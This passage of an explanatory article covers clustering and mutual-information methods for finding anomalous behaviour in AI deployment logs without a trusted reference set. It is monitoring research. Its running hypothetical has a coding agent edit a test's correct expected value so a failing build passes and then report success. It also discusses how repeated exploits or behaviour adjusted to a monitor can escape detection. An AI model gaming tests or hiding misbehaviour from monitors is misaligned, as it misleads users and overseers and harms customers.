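# Detecting anomalous AI behaviour by clustering, without a clean reference set

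## What is being looked for, and what does it mean to have no reference?

Anomaly detection is the search for records that differ from most of a dataset. Banks use it on card payments, and security teams use it on network traffic. Researchers now also apply it to the behaviour of AI systems, hoping to notice a model that cheats, leaks data or ignores its instructions before anyone has written a rule against that behaviour. Such monitoring usually compares new behaviour with a reference set of examples that someone has certified as normal. Clustering can work without a reference set. An algorithm groups unlabelled records by similarity or by mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another), and reviewers then look for problems in groups that are small, far from the others or specific to one system.

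### The contents of a log

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide whose lead authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, uses "log" for any record that the use of an AI system generates. This includes what the model received (user messages, prompts, instructions), what it produced (answers, written reasoning, calls to tools), what its environment returned (tool outputs, terminal responses) and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. A deployment log is a log of a model in real use. A transcript is the part of it that covers one conversation or agent run.

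The guide separates chatbots from agents. A chatbot converses with a user over several turns and may use a tool when a request calls for one. An agent runs in a loop towards a goal and chooses its own steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code runner, so its log is mostly actions and their results.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a nightly build that fails on one billing test. The agent runs the test suite, and the log records both the command and its output. 213 tests pass and one fails, because the program computes an invoice total of 20.99 where the test expects 19.99, the correct total according to the company's price list. The agent opens the test file, changes the expected value to 20.99, runs the suite again and tells the user that the build passes. The metadata include the model version, the running time (74 seconds) and the number of tokens (about 6,000), which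 are the word fragments that language models read and write. Customers will now pay too much, but each action in the run is one that coding agents routinely perform.

### Anomalies, and why they are not the same as misbehaviour

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a record that is improbable under normal behaviour. A record $x$ is anomalous when $p^+(x) \le \tau$, where $p^+$ is the probability density of normal records and $\tau$ is a threshold low enough that few normal records have a density below it. Nobody knows $p^+$ for a deployed model, so an analyst has to estimate it from data.

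*Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009), a standard survey, distinguishes three kinds of anomaly. A point anomaly is a record that is odd by itself, such as a card payment far larger than anything the cardholder normally spends. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its circumstances. In the survey's example, a shopper usually spends $100 a week but spends $1,000 in the week of Christmas, so a $1,000 bill is anomalous in July but not in December. In the notation above, the relevant density is then $p^+(x \mid t)$, the density given a context $t$. A collective anomaly is a set of records that are odd only when taken together. In a computer's event log, a buffer overflow, a remote login and a file transfer may each occur for innocent reasons, but in that order they fit a break-in followed by the copying of data.

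Agent logs contain all of these. If an agent that answers questions about train times deletes a database, that is a point anomaly. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026), a paper on a detector for agent runs, describes a contextual anomaly in which a telephone company's agent handles roaming charges and a handset upgrade, then searches for new applications to download. The search is a sensible action but doesn't belong in that job. The invented billing run is harder to classify. A single edit to a test's expected value looks like maintenance, since tests go out of date. A few hundred such edits in a month, each made just after the test had failed, would be a collective anomaly, and an analyst who read the transcripts one at a time could miss it.

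Whether a transcript is anomalous depends on how rare it is, so a reviewer still has to judge whether it shows misbehaviour. The first customer to write in Faroese produces an anomalous transcript without any misbehaviour. If a coding agent disables inconvenient tests in a third of its runs, that misbehaviour is too common to be an anomaly. Ruff and colleagues describe a distinction that some researchers draw between an anomaly, which a different process has generated, an outlier, which is a rare product of the normal process, and a novelty, which comes from a new region of a normal process that is itself changing. With cats as the normal class, a dog would be an anomaly, a rare breed an outlier and a new breed a novelty. They then drop the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same. For monitoring, this means that a low-density score cannot distinguish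 a model that has begun to deceive its users from a model whose users have started asking about a new hobby.

An AI system may also conceal its anomalous behaviour. Chandola and colleagues point out that malicious actors adapt so that their actions appear normal. They had fraudsters and intruders in mind, but the point applies to any system that can adjust its behaviour in response to a monitor.

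### Three settings

What an analyst can do with a deployment log depends on what else is to hand.

The most comfortable position is to have a trusted reference set, a body of examples that somebody has certified as normal. The analyst fits a description of normality to those examples and measures how far each new record lies from it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) is a clean instance. Its "quirky" models answer truthfully when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make systematic errors when the name is Bob. The experimenters took Alice's easy questions as the reference, turned each question into a list of numbers $x$ drawn from the model's internal layers, and computed the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those lists. The score of a new example is its Mahalanobis distance,

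$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)},$$

which is ordinary distance from the mean after a correction for how much the data vary in each direction. The test was to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Both differ from the reference, and the design was deliberate: in practice, trusted data may exist only for easy cases. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, work in the same setting, with detectors that flag points from a test environment that differ substantially from the training environment.

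Sometimes no records have been certified as clean, but there is a comparison group, which is a second set of records from another model's runs on the same tasks or the same model's runs on different tasks. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) uses comparison groups to look for actions that one group performs much more often than the others. The comparison group may also be full of misbehaviour, because the method only needs the misbehaviour to be more common in some groups than in others. It will miss a habit that is equally common in all of them.

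The barest setting has one unlabelled pile of records and nothing beside it. Ruff and colleagues write the distribution behind such a pile as a mixture,

$$P = (1-\eta)\,P^{+} + \eta\,P^{-},$$

where $P^{+}$ generates the normal records, $P^{-}$ generates the anomalous ones and $\eta$ is the contamination, the share of the pile that is anomalous. The analyst sees draws from $P$ and has no direct view of either part. To get any further, something has to be assumed, and the usual assumption is that $\eta$ is small. If normal records do not far outnumber anomalies, Chandola and colleagues warn, techniques of this kind suffer from a high rate of false alarms. "Reference-free" describes any method that uses neither labels nor a trusted set. In its strict form it has no comparison group either.

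### Why not simply collect a clean reference?

The model's own past behaviour is the obvious source of normal examples, but it may already contain the fault. Ruff and colleagues give the example of an industrial machine that had begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers were collecting data on its healthy state. The problem is worse for a language model. If the habit of silencing tests came from training, it has been present since release, and the operator has no earlier fault-free period to use as a reference.

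One way to get a clean reference set would be to read the old logs and remove whatever is wrong, but Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript impractical for large datasets and recommend reading samples. A simple search can't establish that the logs are clean either. When they looked for refusals in the transcripts of a security evaluation, they first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able" and found a few cases. Further reading showed that models refused in varied language, sometimes using none of the listed words. Refusals are fairly conspicuous, and subtler faults, or faults that nobody has yet thought of, are harder to search for. Ruff and colleagues, writing about anomaly detection in general, judge that data whose every example is confidently normal are rather rare in practice.

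Published results differ on how much a few anomalies in the reference data harm detection. *An Evidence-Based Post-Hoc Adjustment Framework for Anomaly Detection Under Data Contamination* (2025) explains that as contamination rises, the fitted model of normality shifts towards the anomalous regions and separates the two classes less well. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) calls the damage severe. But *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) reports only a slow decline on news articles when up to 10% of the training data was anomalous, and in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) performance fell gently when up to 5% of the trusted set carried the trigger that the detector was supposed to catch. These last two results are encouraging for anyone with a nearly clean reference set, but the researchers added the contamination themselves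 and knew how much there was. According to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, the contamination rate is rarely available in real security operations, and many methods that claim robustness need it as an input.

Many papers call a method "unsupervised" even when it was trained only on normal examples, which amount to a clean reference set. *Angel or Devil* (2024), on time series, even states that unsupervised detection requires a clean training set. Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi (2025), in *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning*, object that whoever selected the normal videos has already supplied label information. Chandola and colleagues call training on normal examples alone "semisupervised". Ruff and colleagues find that confusing and reserve the word for training on data that include some labelled examples alongside the unlabelled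 ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* uses "fully unsupervised" for cases where the training data contain anomalies. Because usage varies, it is safer to check where the training records came from than to rely on the term. Advani's detector, for instance, needs no labelled failures to fit its model, but it was trained on 5,752 runs classed as good, and its alarm threshold came from a labelled validation set.

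### From log to groups

*LLM4Log* (2026), a review of how language models are used to analyse software logs, finds that studies of anomaly detection commonly cut the log into sessions or windows, encode each one, and compute a score or a label. Clustering adds a grouping step, and methods for language model logs now usually add a summary as well. One example is Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, described in *Clio* (2024). It extracts a description of one facet of each conversation, such as the task the user set, converts the description into an embedding, groups the embeddings, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy that an analyst can browse from broad categories to narrow ones.

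Each step limits what can be found later, starting with the choice of unit. Dubois and colleagues distinguish signals in single messages, in whole transcripts and across populations of transcripts. In the billing example, the fatal edit is one file edit among thousands if the unit is a single action, and part of one successful repair among thousands if the unit is the whole run. A unit that joins a failed test to the action after it would preserve the combination that reveals the problem, but an analyst must already suspect something to choose that unit.

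Raw text tends to group by subject, so billing work is grouped with other billing work whatever the agent did. To avoid this, Zhong and colleagues have a language model restate each action in general terms before they compare actions. However, the summary may leave out what mattered. For example, "Updated a test to match current output" fairly describes the billing edit but makes it sound innocent.

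An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that represents a text or an action so that similar items lie close together. The simplest way to represent a long run by one embedding is to average the embeddings of its steps, but this dilutes the evidence of a single unusual step. If one step among $n$ deviates from the usual by $d$, the average moves by only $d/n$. Advani tried three standard detectors on such averages. Their F1 scores (a combined measure of what share of alarms are right and what share of anomalies raise an alarm, with a maximum of 1) were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69. GPT-5 had created the anomalies by inserting one to three wrong steps into good runs, and they made up almost half of the test data. Anomalies would be much rarer in a live log, so the scores would be lower.

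K-means is one of the two families of algorithm used for most of the grouping. The analyst first chooses a number of groups, $k$. The algorithm places $k$ centres among the embeddings, assigns every record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between records and their centres, though the result can depend on where the centres started. Every record ends up in some group, however badly it fits. If $k$ is too small, a handful of strange transcripts is absorbed into the nearest large group, and if it is too large, ordinary behaviour splits into fragments that look strange. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues list this sensitivity to $k$ among the main weaknesses of clustering for anomaly detection.

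Density-based clustering groups records that are packed closely together. In DBSCAN, its best-known form, the analyst sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A record with at least that many neighbours within the radius is a core point. Core points within the radius of one another join the same group, along with any other records within the radius of a core point. The algorithm leaves the remaining records ungrouped as noise. The analyst does not have to choose the number of groups, and groups can have any shape. However, a single radius works poorly when some kinds of normal work are densely packed and others are sparse, so a later variant, HDBSCAN, looks for groups at many density levels.

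### From groups to alarms

Flagging misbehaviour from a grouping requires a rule that turns the grouping into a score, and every such rule is based on a guess about what misbehaviour looks like.

One rule is to suspect small clusters. It assumes that misbehaviour is rare and different enough from normal work to be clustered separately. Whether a small cluster deserves attention depends on the purpose of the analysis. In one example, *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), a study of how to improve agents, used k-means to sort an access-control agent's answers into a group of 58, a group of 37 and three groups of one answer each. It treated the three single answers as negligible, whereas a monitor following the small-cluster rule would have sent them to a reviewer first.

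The distance from a point $x$ to the centre $c$ of its assigned cluster, $\lVert x - c \rVert$, suits misbehaviour that is a distorted version of some ordinary task. It also needs clusters of roughly similar spread, since otherwise it keeps flagging points at the edges of the loosest cluster. It fails on repeated misbehaviour, because two hundred near-identical exploits can form their own cluster, where each has a distance near zero.

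The low-density rule also fails when anomalies are repeated. It scores each record $x$ by $-\log \hat{p}(x)$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimated density of all the records, so isolated records score high. Ruff and colleagues show that some well-known density methods assume anomalies are spread evenly over the space of possible records. That may be reasonable for accidents, but an agent that has found a trick that works will use it again, and the more often it does so, the denser that region becomes and the lower its records score.

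Some algorithms give each record a probability of belonging to each group, $p(k \mid x)$. The score can then be the uncertainty of the assignment, measured for example by the entropy $-\sum_k p(k \mid x)\log p(k \mid x)$. The guess here is that misbehaviour falls between recognised kinds of work, as when a run begins as a repair and ends as a search for passwords. A very strange record can still score low if it is far from every group but clearly closer to one than to the rest.

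Detecting over-representation requires a comparison group. Suppose that 300 of one model's 10,000 actions fall in a certain cluster, against 10 of another model's 10,000. The 30-fold difference makes the cluster worth inspecting, even though it is too large for the small-cluster rule to flag. The over-representation rule assumes that misbehaviour is more common in some models than in others, rather than that it is rare. Many differences between models are harmless because they reflect legitimate strategy; as Zhong and colleagues put it, "Not every distributional anomaly is misbehavior".

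A person therefore has to read what the score flags. Chandola and colleagues prefer scores to bare labels of normal or anomalous because an analyst can start at the top of a ranked list and stop when time runs out. They also note that with millions of records, a false-alarm rate of a few percent is enough to overwhelm an analyst, a problem that grows as real misbehaviour becomes rarer. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading a few turns on either side of the moment of interest. In the billing run, this would reveal the fault. The edit alone shows only a new number in a test file. To see that the old number was right, the analyst has to compare the failed test just before the edit with the price list.

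## How does clustering by mutual information work?

Clustering by mutual information searches for a way to label records so that knowing a record's label reduces uncertainty about its content as much as possible, and vice versa. Unlike K-means and DBSCAN, it does not need distances between embeddings. It can therefore produce clusters of almost any shape, but the clusters may also be meaningless.

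### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Let $Y$ be the cluster of a record drawn at random from a log, and let $p(y)$ be the share of records in cluster $y$. The entropy of $Y$ is

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\ln p(y).$$

Entropy measures how uncertain someone would be about a record's cluster before seeing the record. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when all the records are in one cluster, $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for two clusters of equal size, and $\ln K$ for $K$ clusters of equal size, which is the maximum for $K$ clusters.

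The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(q_1\,\|\,q_2) = \sum_z q_1(z)\,\ln\frac{q_1(z)}{q_2(z)}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the distributions, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. The divergence of (0.9, 0.1) from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368 nats, but the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.9, 0.1) is 0.511 nats.

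Mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution of records and labels and the distribution that would hold if the two were unrelated:

$$I(X;Y) = D\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\big).$$

It is zero exactly when the label is independent of the record, and it can never exceed $H(Y)$.

### From the definition to a usable formula

*A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information* (Ohl, Mattei and Precioso, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of clustering model. A generative model describes how each cluster produces its records, for instance as a bell-shaped cloud of points. A discriminative model only outputs $p_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that record $x$ belongs to each cluster, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. The simplest discriminative model is logistic regression. For each cluster, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the record's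 embedding, and the softmax function turns the $K$ sums into probabilities that add up to 1. A neural network can also compute these probabilities, with more flexible boundaries between clusters.

The definition of mutual information contains $p(x)$, the density of the records, which nobody knows. Fortunately it cancels. Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p_\theta(y \mid x)$,

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(x)\,p_\theta(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D\big(p_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y)\big)\Big],$$

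where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over records. The logarithm of the ratio splits into two parts. The average of $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over all records is just the cluster share $p_\theta(y)$, so the result is

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

The second term, the conditional entropy, is the average uncertainty that remains about the label after the model processes the record. The score is therefore high only when the clusters are evenly used, which raises $H(Y)$, and the assignments are confident, which lowers $H(Y \mid X)$. Ohl and colleagues trace the criterion to Bridle and colleagues (1992), who called the first property fairness and the second firmness.

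Four records and two clusters are enough to show why the criterion needs both.

| Probability of cluster 1 for the four records | $H(Y)$ | $H(Y \mid X)$ | $I(X;Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.413 | 0.280 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

A model learns nothing useful if it gives each record an equal probability of being in every cluster, which uses the clusters evenly, or if it puts all the records in one cluster with complete confidence.

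### Computing and maximising the score

Both terms can be estimated from a sample. For a batch of $n$ records, the program runs the model on each record and averages the outputs to estimate the cluster shares, $\hat p(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i p_\theta(y \mid x_i)$. It computes the entropy of that average, then the entropy of each record's own probabilities, and subtracts the mean of the second from the first:

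$$\hat I = -\sum_y \hat p(y)\ln \hat p(y) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x_i)\ln p_\theta(y \mid x_i).$$

Each step is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any one weight would change $\hat I$. Gradient ascent moves all the weights slightly in the direction that raises $\hat I$, then repeats with another batch until $\hat I$ stops rising. The program then assigns each record to its most probable cluster. Assigning a later record takes only one pass through the trained model, which is convenient for a growing log.

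The procedure is much like training an ordinary classifier, which learns by reducing the divergence between its outputs and the correct labels. Clustering by mutual information instead increases the divergence between each output and the average output, so it needs no labels. The true cluster shares $p_\theta(y)$ are unknown, so the program uses an estimate $q(y)$. The average divergence from $q$ equals $I(X;Y) + D(p_\theta(y)\,\|\,q(y))$, which overstates the mutual information by the second term. Ohl and colleagues expect this error to be negligible in practice.

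### Why a perfect score can mean nothing

Ohl and colleagues describe a model that can give any record any label, regardless of content. It stores a separate set of $K$ probabilities for every record and treats them all as free parameters. With hard labels, which have a probability of 1 for one cluster and 0 for the rest, $H(Y \mid X)$ is zero. Then $I = H(Y)$, which reaches its maximum of $\ln K$ whenever the clusters are equal in size, whatever the records contain. With six records and two clusters, there are 20 ways to label three records 1 and three records 2, and all 20 score the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. With 900 records and three clusters, more than $10^{400}$ labellings reach the maximum.

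The tutorial illustrates this with points from three round, bell-shaped clouds. Optimising the free memberships by mutual information alone produced clusters that matched none of the three clouds. With an added term based on the positions of the points, the same free model separated the clouds correctly. Ohl and colleagues also cite earlier work by Corduneanu and Jaakkola (2002), who found in experiments that the score did not depend on which samples went into which cluster, provided that the clusters were balanced, and by Ver Steeg and colleagues (2014), who showed a similar failure on a mixture of uniform distributions.

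Practical systems restrict the labels more than this. A logistic regression can only divide the embedding space with flat boundaries, so near neighbours usually share a label. This reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. Suppose half the transcripts in a log are in English and half in German, and half of those in each language include a failed test. A confident split by language and a confident split by failed tests would both score 0.693 nats. Which one the program finds depends on what is easy to separate in the embeddings and on the initial weights. An analyst looking for clusters of behaviour can therefore get clusters of vocabulary, and can't tell this from the score.

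### How later methods constrained the labels

Much of the later work adds some constraint that ties labels to content, and that constraint largely decides what the clusters mean.

Krause and colleagues (2010) introduced regularised information maximisation, which subtracts a penalty for large weights from the mutual information. Large weights make the probabilities jump from 0 to 1 across a very thin boundary, so a model can be confident about nearly every record wherever the boundary runs. With smaller weights the change is gradual, so records near the boundary stay uncertain and lower the score. This favours boundaries that run through regions with few records. Krause and colleagues also offered a version that uses similarities between records instead of raw features, which allows curved boundaries.

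The information bottleneck method of Tishby and colleagues (2000) compresses the records into a small number of codes while keeping as much information as possible about a second variable, such as a topic label. The second variable gives the clusters their meaning by defining what counts as relevant, but the original method requires data on it. Slonim and colleagues (2005) adapted the method to plain clustering by replacing information about the second variable with a measure of similarity within clusters.

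Even with a good constraint, gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum. Sugiyama, Yamada and colleagues (2011), in *Information-Maximization Clustering based on Squared-Loss Mutual Information*, avoided the search by changing the measure. They replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the Pearson divergence, which squares where the other takes a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{SMI} = \frac{1}{2}\int\sum_y p(x)\,p(y)\left(\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} - 1\right)^2 dx.$$

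This measure is also zero exactly when records and labels are independent. Its advantage is that the program can compute the solution directly, from the leading eigenvectors of a matrix of similarities between records and their nearest neighbours. The program can use the same criterion to choose the number of neighbours. What the clusters mean depends on the similarity matrix, since two records can draw each other into the same cluster only if the chosen similarity measure rates them as alike.

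*Semi-Supervised Information-Maximization Clustering* (Calandriello, Niu and Sugiyama, 2013) gives a further reason to avoid the logarithm, which makes ordinary mutual information sensitive to outliers. The paper's extension lets a person specify that certain pairs of records belong together or apart. It reports that links for 0.1% of all possible pairs were enough on a set of 4,601 e-mails. That is roughly 10,600 links, all generated from the true labels, and an analyst who knew that much about a log would no longer be working without labels.

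Neural networks made the need for constraints more pressing, because a flexible network can come close to the free labelling described above. Hu and colleagues (2017) required that a small disturbance of a record should leave its cluster unchanged. Ji, Henriques and Vedaldi (2018), in *Invariant Information Clustering for Unsupervised Image Classification and Segmentation*, built the whole objective on that idea. They took an image $x$ and an altered copy $x'$, perhaps flipped or recoloured, and maximised the mutual information between the two labels, $I(Y;Y')$. The network labels both versions of every image in the batch. The program then fills a table $P$ with $K$ rows and $K$ columns, whose entry $P_{cc'}$ is the average probability that the original falls in cluster $c$ and the copy in cluster $c'$, and computes

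$$I(Y;Y') = \sum_{c}\sum_{c'} P_{cc'}\,\ln\frac{P_{cc'}}{P_c\,P_{c'}},$$

where $P_c$ and $P_{c'}$ are the row and column totals. If two evenly used clusters agree on 90% of pairs, the score is 0.368 nats. With perfect agreement it rises to 0.693, and the general maximum is again $\ln K$, for clusters of equal size.

Random labels now fail, because an image and its copy would often receive different ones. The network can succeed by grouping images by any property that the alterations leave intact. Ji and colleagues altered colours and also filtered the images so that the network would rely less on colour and more on shape. These choices were sensible for recognising objects but would have been wrong for sorting ripe fruit from unripe. The network could still confuse categories when an image combined features of both, as with a deer whose coat was patterned like a cat's.

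For transcripts, a paraphrase could serve as the altered copy. Suppose an analyst pairs each agent run with a rewritten version that has different file names, customers and amounts. The clusters would then ignore those details, so they should not group runs by customer. In the billing example, however, the agent replaced a correct 19.99 with a wrong 20.99, and clusters that ignore amounts would group that run with the honest repairs.

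GEMINI, a method that Ohl and colleagues published in 2022 (unrelated to Google's models of the same name), puts geometry into the measure itself. Mutual information can also be written as the average divergence between the records of one cluster and all the records. GEMINI keeps that form but allows another measure $D$ in place of the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$I_D(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[D\big(p(x \mid y)\,\|\,p(x)\big)\Big].$$

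One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, the least total work needed to move the probability in one distribution so that it matches another. Another is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of two sets of points after a transformation and which fixed the problem in the three-cloud example. Both depend on where the records lie. A random but balanced partition therefore scores close to zero, because each cluster looks like the whole dataset.

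Mainstream deep clustering has moved towards contrastive learning, in which a network learns embeddings that place altered copies of an item close together and other items far apart. Extra components then turn the embeddings into clusters. These systems do well on image benchmarks, but Ohl and colleagues doubt that mutual information is the reason. They cite findings that high mutual information hardly predicts whether the learned embeddings are useful for a later task, and they think it plausible that the gains come from well-designed networks and regularisers. They also note that the benchmarks consist mostly of images and rarely of tabular data. Good image results are therefore weak evidence that these methods would work on language model logs, because the results may have depended on alterations and architectures with no obvious counterpart in text.

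### What happens to rare groups

The fairness term causes a more specific problem for anomaly detection. With hard assignments, $I = H(Y)$, so the score of a two-cluster solution depends only on the clusters' relative sizes.

| Share of records in the smaller cluster | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 10% | 0.325 |
| 1% | 0.056 |
| 0.1% | 0.008 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 |

If misbehaving runs make up 0.1% of a log, a model that isolates them perfectly scores about 0.008 nats. An even split by language scores almost 90 times as much. The confidence term lowers the score of an even split that cuts through a dense mass of similar records, because many assignments are then uncertain. But the even split scores below the rare-group split only if its conditional entropy exceeds 0.685 nats, which is equivalent to giving every record probabilities of about 56% and 44% for the two clusters.

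Adding a third cluster doesn't help much. Once the log is split by language, separating the rare runs from their half adds about 0.007 nats of mutual information, while cutting either half into two equal parts adds 0.347. The criterion also favours clusters of equal size, which undermines the rule of suspecting small clusters. An anomaly that might have formed its own small cluster under a density-based method tends to end up inside a large one.

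Squared-loss information lacks this bias against small clusters. For hard assignments, the formula of Sugiyama and colleagues reduces to $(K-1)/2$, where $K$ is the number of clusters, whatever their sizes. With two clusters, isolating 0.1% of the records and splitting them evenly therefore both score 0.5, and whether the rare group is isolated depends entirely on the similarity matrix. GEMINI partly rewards distance between clusters. Suppose the ordinary records form two tight clumps and a rare group of 0.1% lies far from both. With two clusters and the Wasserstein distance, isolating the rare group scores higher than separating the clumps only if the group is about 500 times as far away as the clumps are from each other. A billing run that looks almost identical to an honest repair will never be that far away.

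The most direct remedy is to use many more clusters. With $K = 1{,}000$, equal clusters hold 0.1% of the records each, so a group of that size is exactly the size the criterion favours. Ji and colleagues used extra clusters during training, in an auxiliary output that they ignored at test time. Without it, accuracy on one image benchmark fell from 59.6% to 43.8%. However, they added it to learn from images of irrelevant classes and to enrich the network's features, and the result doesn't show that extra clusters isolate rare items. For a log of a million records, a reviewer would face 1,000 clusters of about 1,000 records each, and could no longer use size to decide which to open first.

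A large $K$ also makes the batch estimate less reliable. A batch of 256 records can't fill 1,000 clusters, and a group that makes up 0.1% of records is missing from about 77% of such batches. In those batches, the fairness term spreads ordinary records over the available clusters, including the one that the rare group had occupied.

The analyst can instead drop the assumption that clusters should be equal. Because $H(Y) = \ln K - D(p(y)\,\|\,u)$, where $u$ gives every cluster the same share, maximising entropy pulls the cluster sizes towards $u$. Replacing $u$ with unequal targets such as 99.9% and 0.1% removes the pull towards an even split. Sugiyama and colleagues let the user set such targets $\pi_y$ and recommend equal ones if the true shares are unknown, to avoid biasing the result. For a log in which misbehaviour is rare, equal targets are a strong and almost certainly false assumption.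 Setting unequal targets requires an estimate of the share of misbehaviour in the log, which an operator seldom has. Even the right targets only fix how many records go into the small cluster, so if each record's label can be chosen freely, any 0.1% of the log would satisfy them.

A softer version changes the weight of the entropy term. Ji and colleagues raised it to 1.5 for two image datasets and gained between 1.2% and 3.2%. They justified the higher weight on the grounds that those datasets are balanced. By the same reasoning, a lower weight suits a log with rare groups. If the weight is too low, though, the term no longer stops the model from putting everything into one cluster.

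The remaining option is to split clusters again. If each round divides every cluster in half and the rare group stays together, the group's share of its cluster doubles each time, from 0.1% to 0.2% and upward. After nine rounds, it makes up about half of one of the 512 clusters, and separating it in the tenth round adds nearly the full 0.693 nats of mutual information within that cluster. This fails if an earlier split divides the group. For example, a first split by language would divide the instances of a trick that an agent uses in both English and German. Ronen and colleagues (2022) built a neural network that splits and merges clusters, using a statistical test to accept or reject each proposed change, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be fixed in advance.

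Standard benchmarks provide little evidence of how well these methods work for rare groups. CIFAR-10, one of the most common, contains 6,000 images of each of its ten classes, so favouring clusters of equal size is correct for that dataset.

### Anomaly detection in images

Two systems show how researchers have used mutual information to find anomalous images, but their training data came with labels or had already been selected as normal.

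Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Unsupervised Image Anomaly Detection*, trained only on normal images, which makes the training data a trusted reference set despite the word "unsupervised" in the title. They began with the quantity a detector ought to maximise, the divergence between normal and anomalous data in the joint distribution of images $x$ and their learned representations $z$. It breaks down into four parts. One is constant, and one can't be computed without anomalies. By assuming that normal and anomalous images are well separated in the representation, Ye and colleagues could drop both and maximise what was left,

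$$I(X;Z) - \beta\,H(Z),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight of the entropy. The assumption is uncomfortable, because separating the two kinds of image is what the training is supposed to achieve.

Clustering rewards high entropy in the labels, which spreads records over all the clusters, but this system penalises entropy. Here $z$ is a list of continuous numbers, and low entropy keeps the representations of normal images compact. Without the penalty ($\beta = 0$), which leaves mutual information alone, training did not converge properly. On CIFAR-10, values of $\beta$ between 0.5 and 40 gave similarly good results, with the best at 20. Because the two methods treat entropy in opposite ways, this system's success can't be counted as a success for the clustering criterion.

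The test conditions were also very different from those of a live log. Ye and colleagues treated each class of images in turn as normal and all the others as anomalous. With ten classes of equal size, nine tenths of the test images were anomalies, and these were plainly different from the normal images, as ships are from horses.

*Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the clustering form of the criterion in a system for finding industrial defects and signs of disease. The system represents normal images with 32 prototypes, each standing for one variety of normal appearance. During training, a mutual-information term encourages the system to assign each image confidently to a prototype and to use the prototypes evenly, so that several of them don't converge on the same variety. Wang and colleagues compute this term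 on normal images only, because it would otherwise pull anomalies towards the normal prototypes. The rest of the system also learns from one or ten labelled anomalies.

Removing the mutual-information term reduced performance moderately, and removing the part that learns the prototypes reduced it more. Wang and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly receives a higher score than a randomly chosen normal image (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On a standard set of industrial images, they varied the term's weight from 0.001 to 1, and the AUC stayed between 0.972 and 0.982. Most of the detection must therefore have come from the other components, which learned from labelled images.

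## When can outliers be identified from unlabelled data alone?

Clustering by mutual information can fail because a program can give any record any label and still reach the top score. This is less of a problem when each item is a long sequence of observations from one source, because all the observations in a sequence must share a label. Statisticians call the search for anomalous sequences outlier hypothesis testing, and have proved that a test can find these sequences without labels or a reference set, given enough data of the right kind.

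### Sequences in place of records

Li, Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Universal Outlier Hypothesis Testing*, considered $M$ sequences of $n$ observations each, most drawn from a typical distribution $\pi$ and a few from an outlying distribution $\mu$. The analyst knows only that the two distributions differ and that every symbol has nonzero probability under both. A "universal" test has to identify the outlying sequences whatever $\pi$ and $\mu$ are. In ordinary outlier detection, by contrast, the odd observations may be scattered through a single sequence.

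In a deployment log, a sequence could be one session of an agent or everything one account did, and the symbols could be tool calls. The test uses only the type of each sequence, which is the relative frequency of each symbol in it. If 35 of a session's 50 calls read a file, 14 edit one and 1 uses the network, its type is (0.70, 0.28, 0.02). The type leaves out the order and contents of the calls.

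When exactly one session is an outlier, the test sets each session aside in turn and measures how much the others still differ among themselves. It picks the session whose removal leaves the rest most alike:

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \sum_{j\neq i} D\Big(\gamma_j \,\Big\|\, \tfrac{1}{M-1}\sum_{k\neq i}\gamma_k\Big),$$

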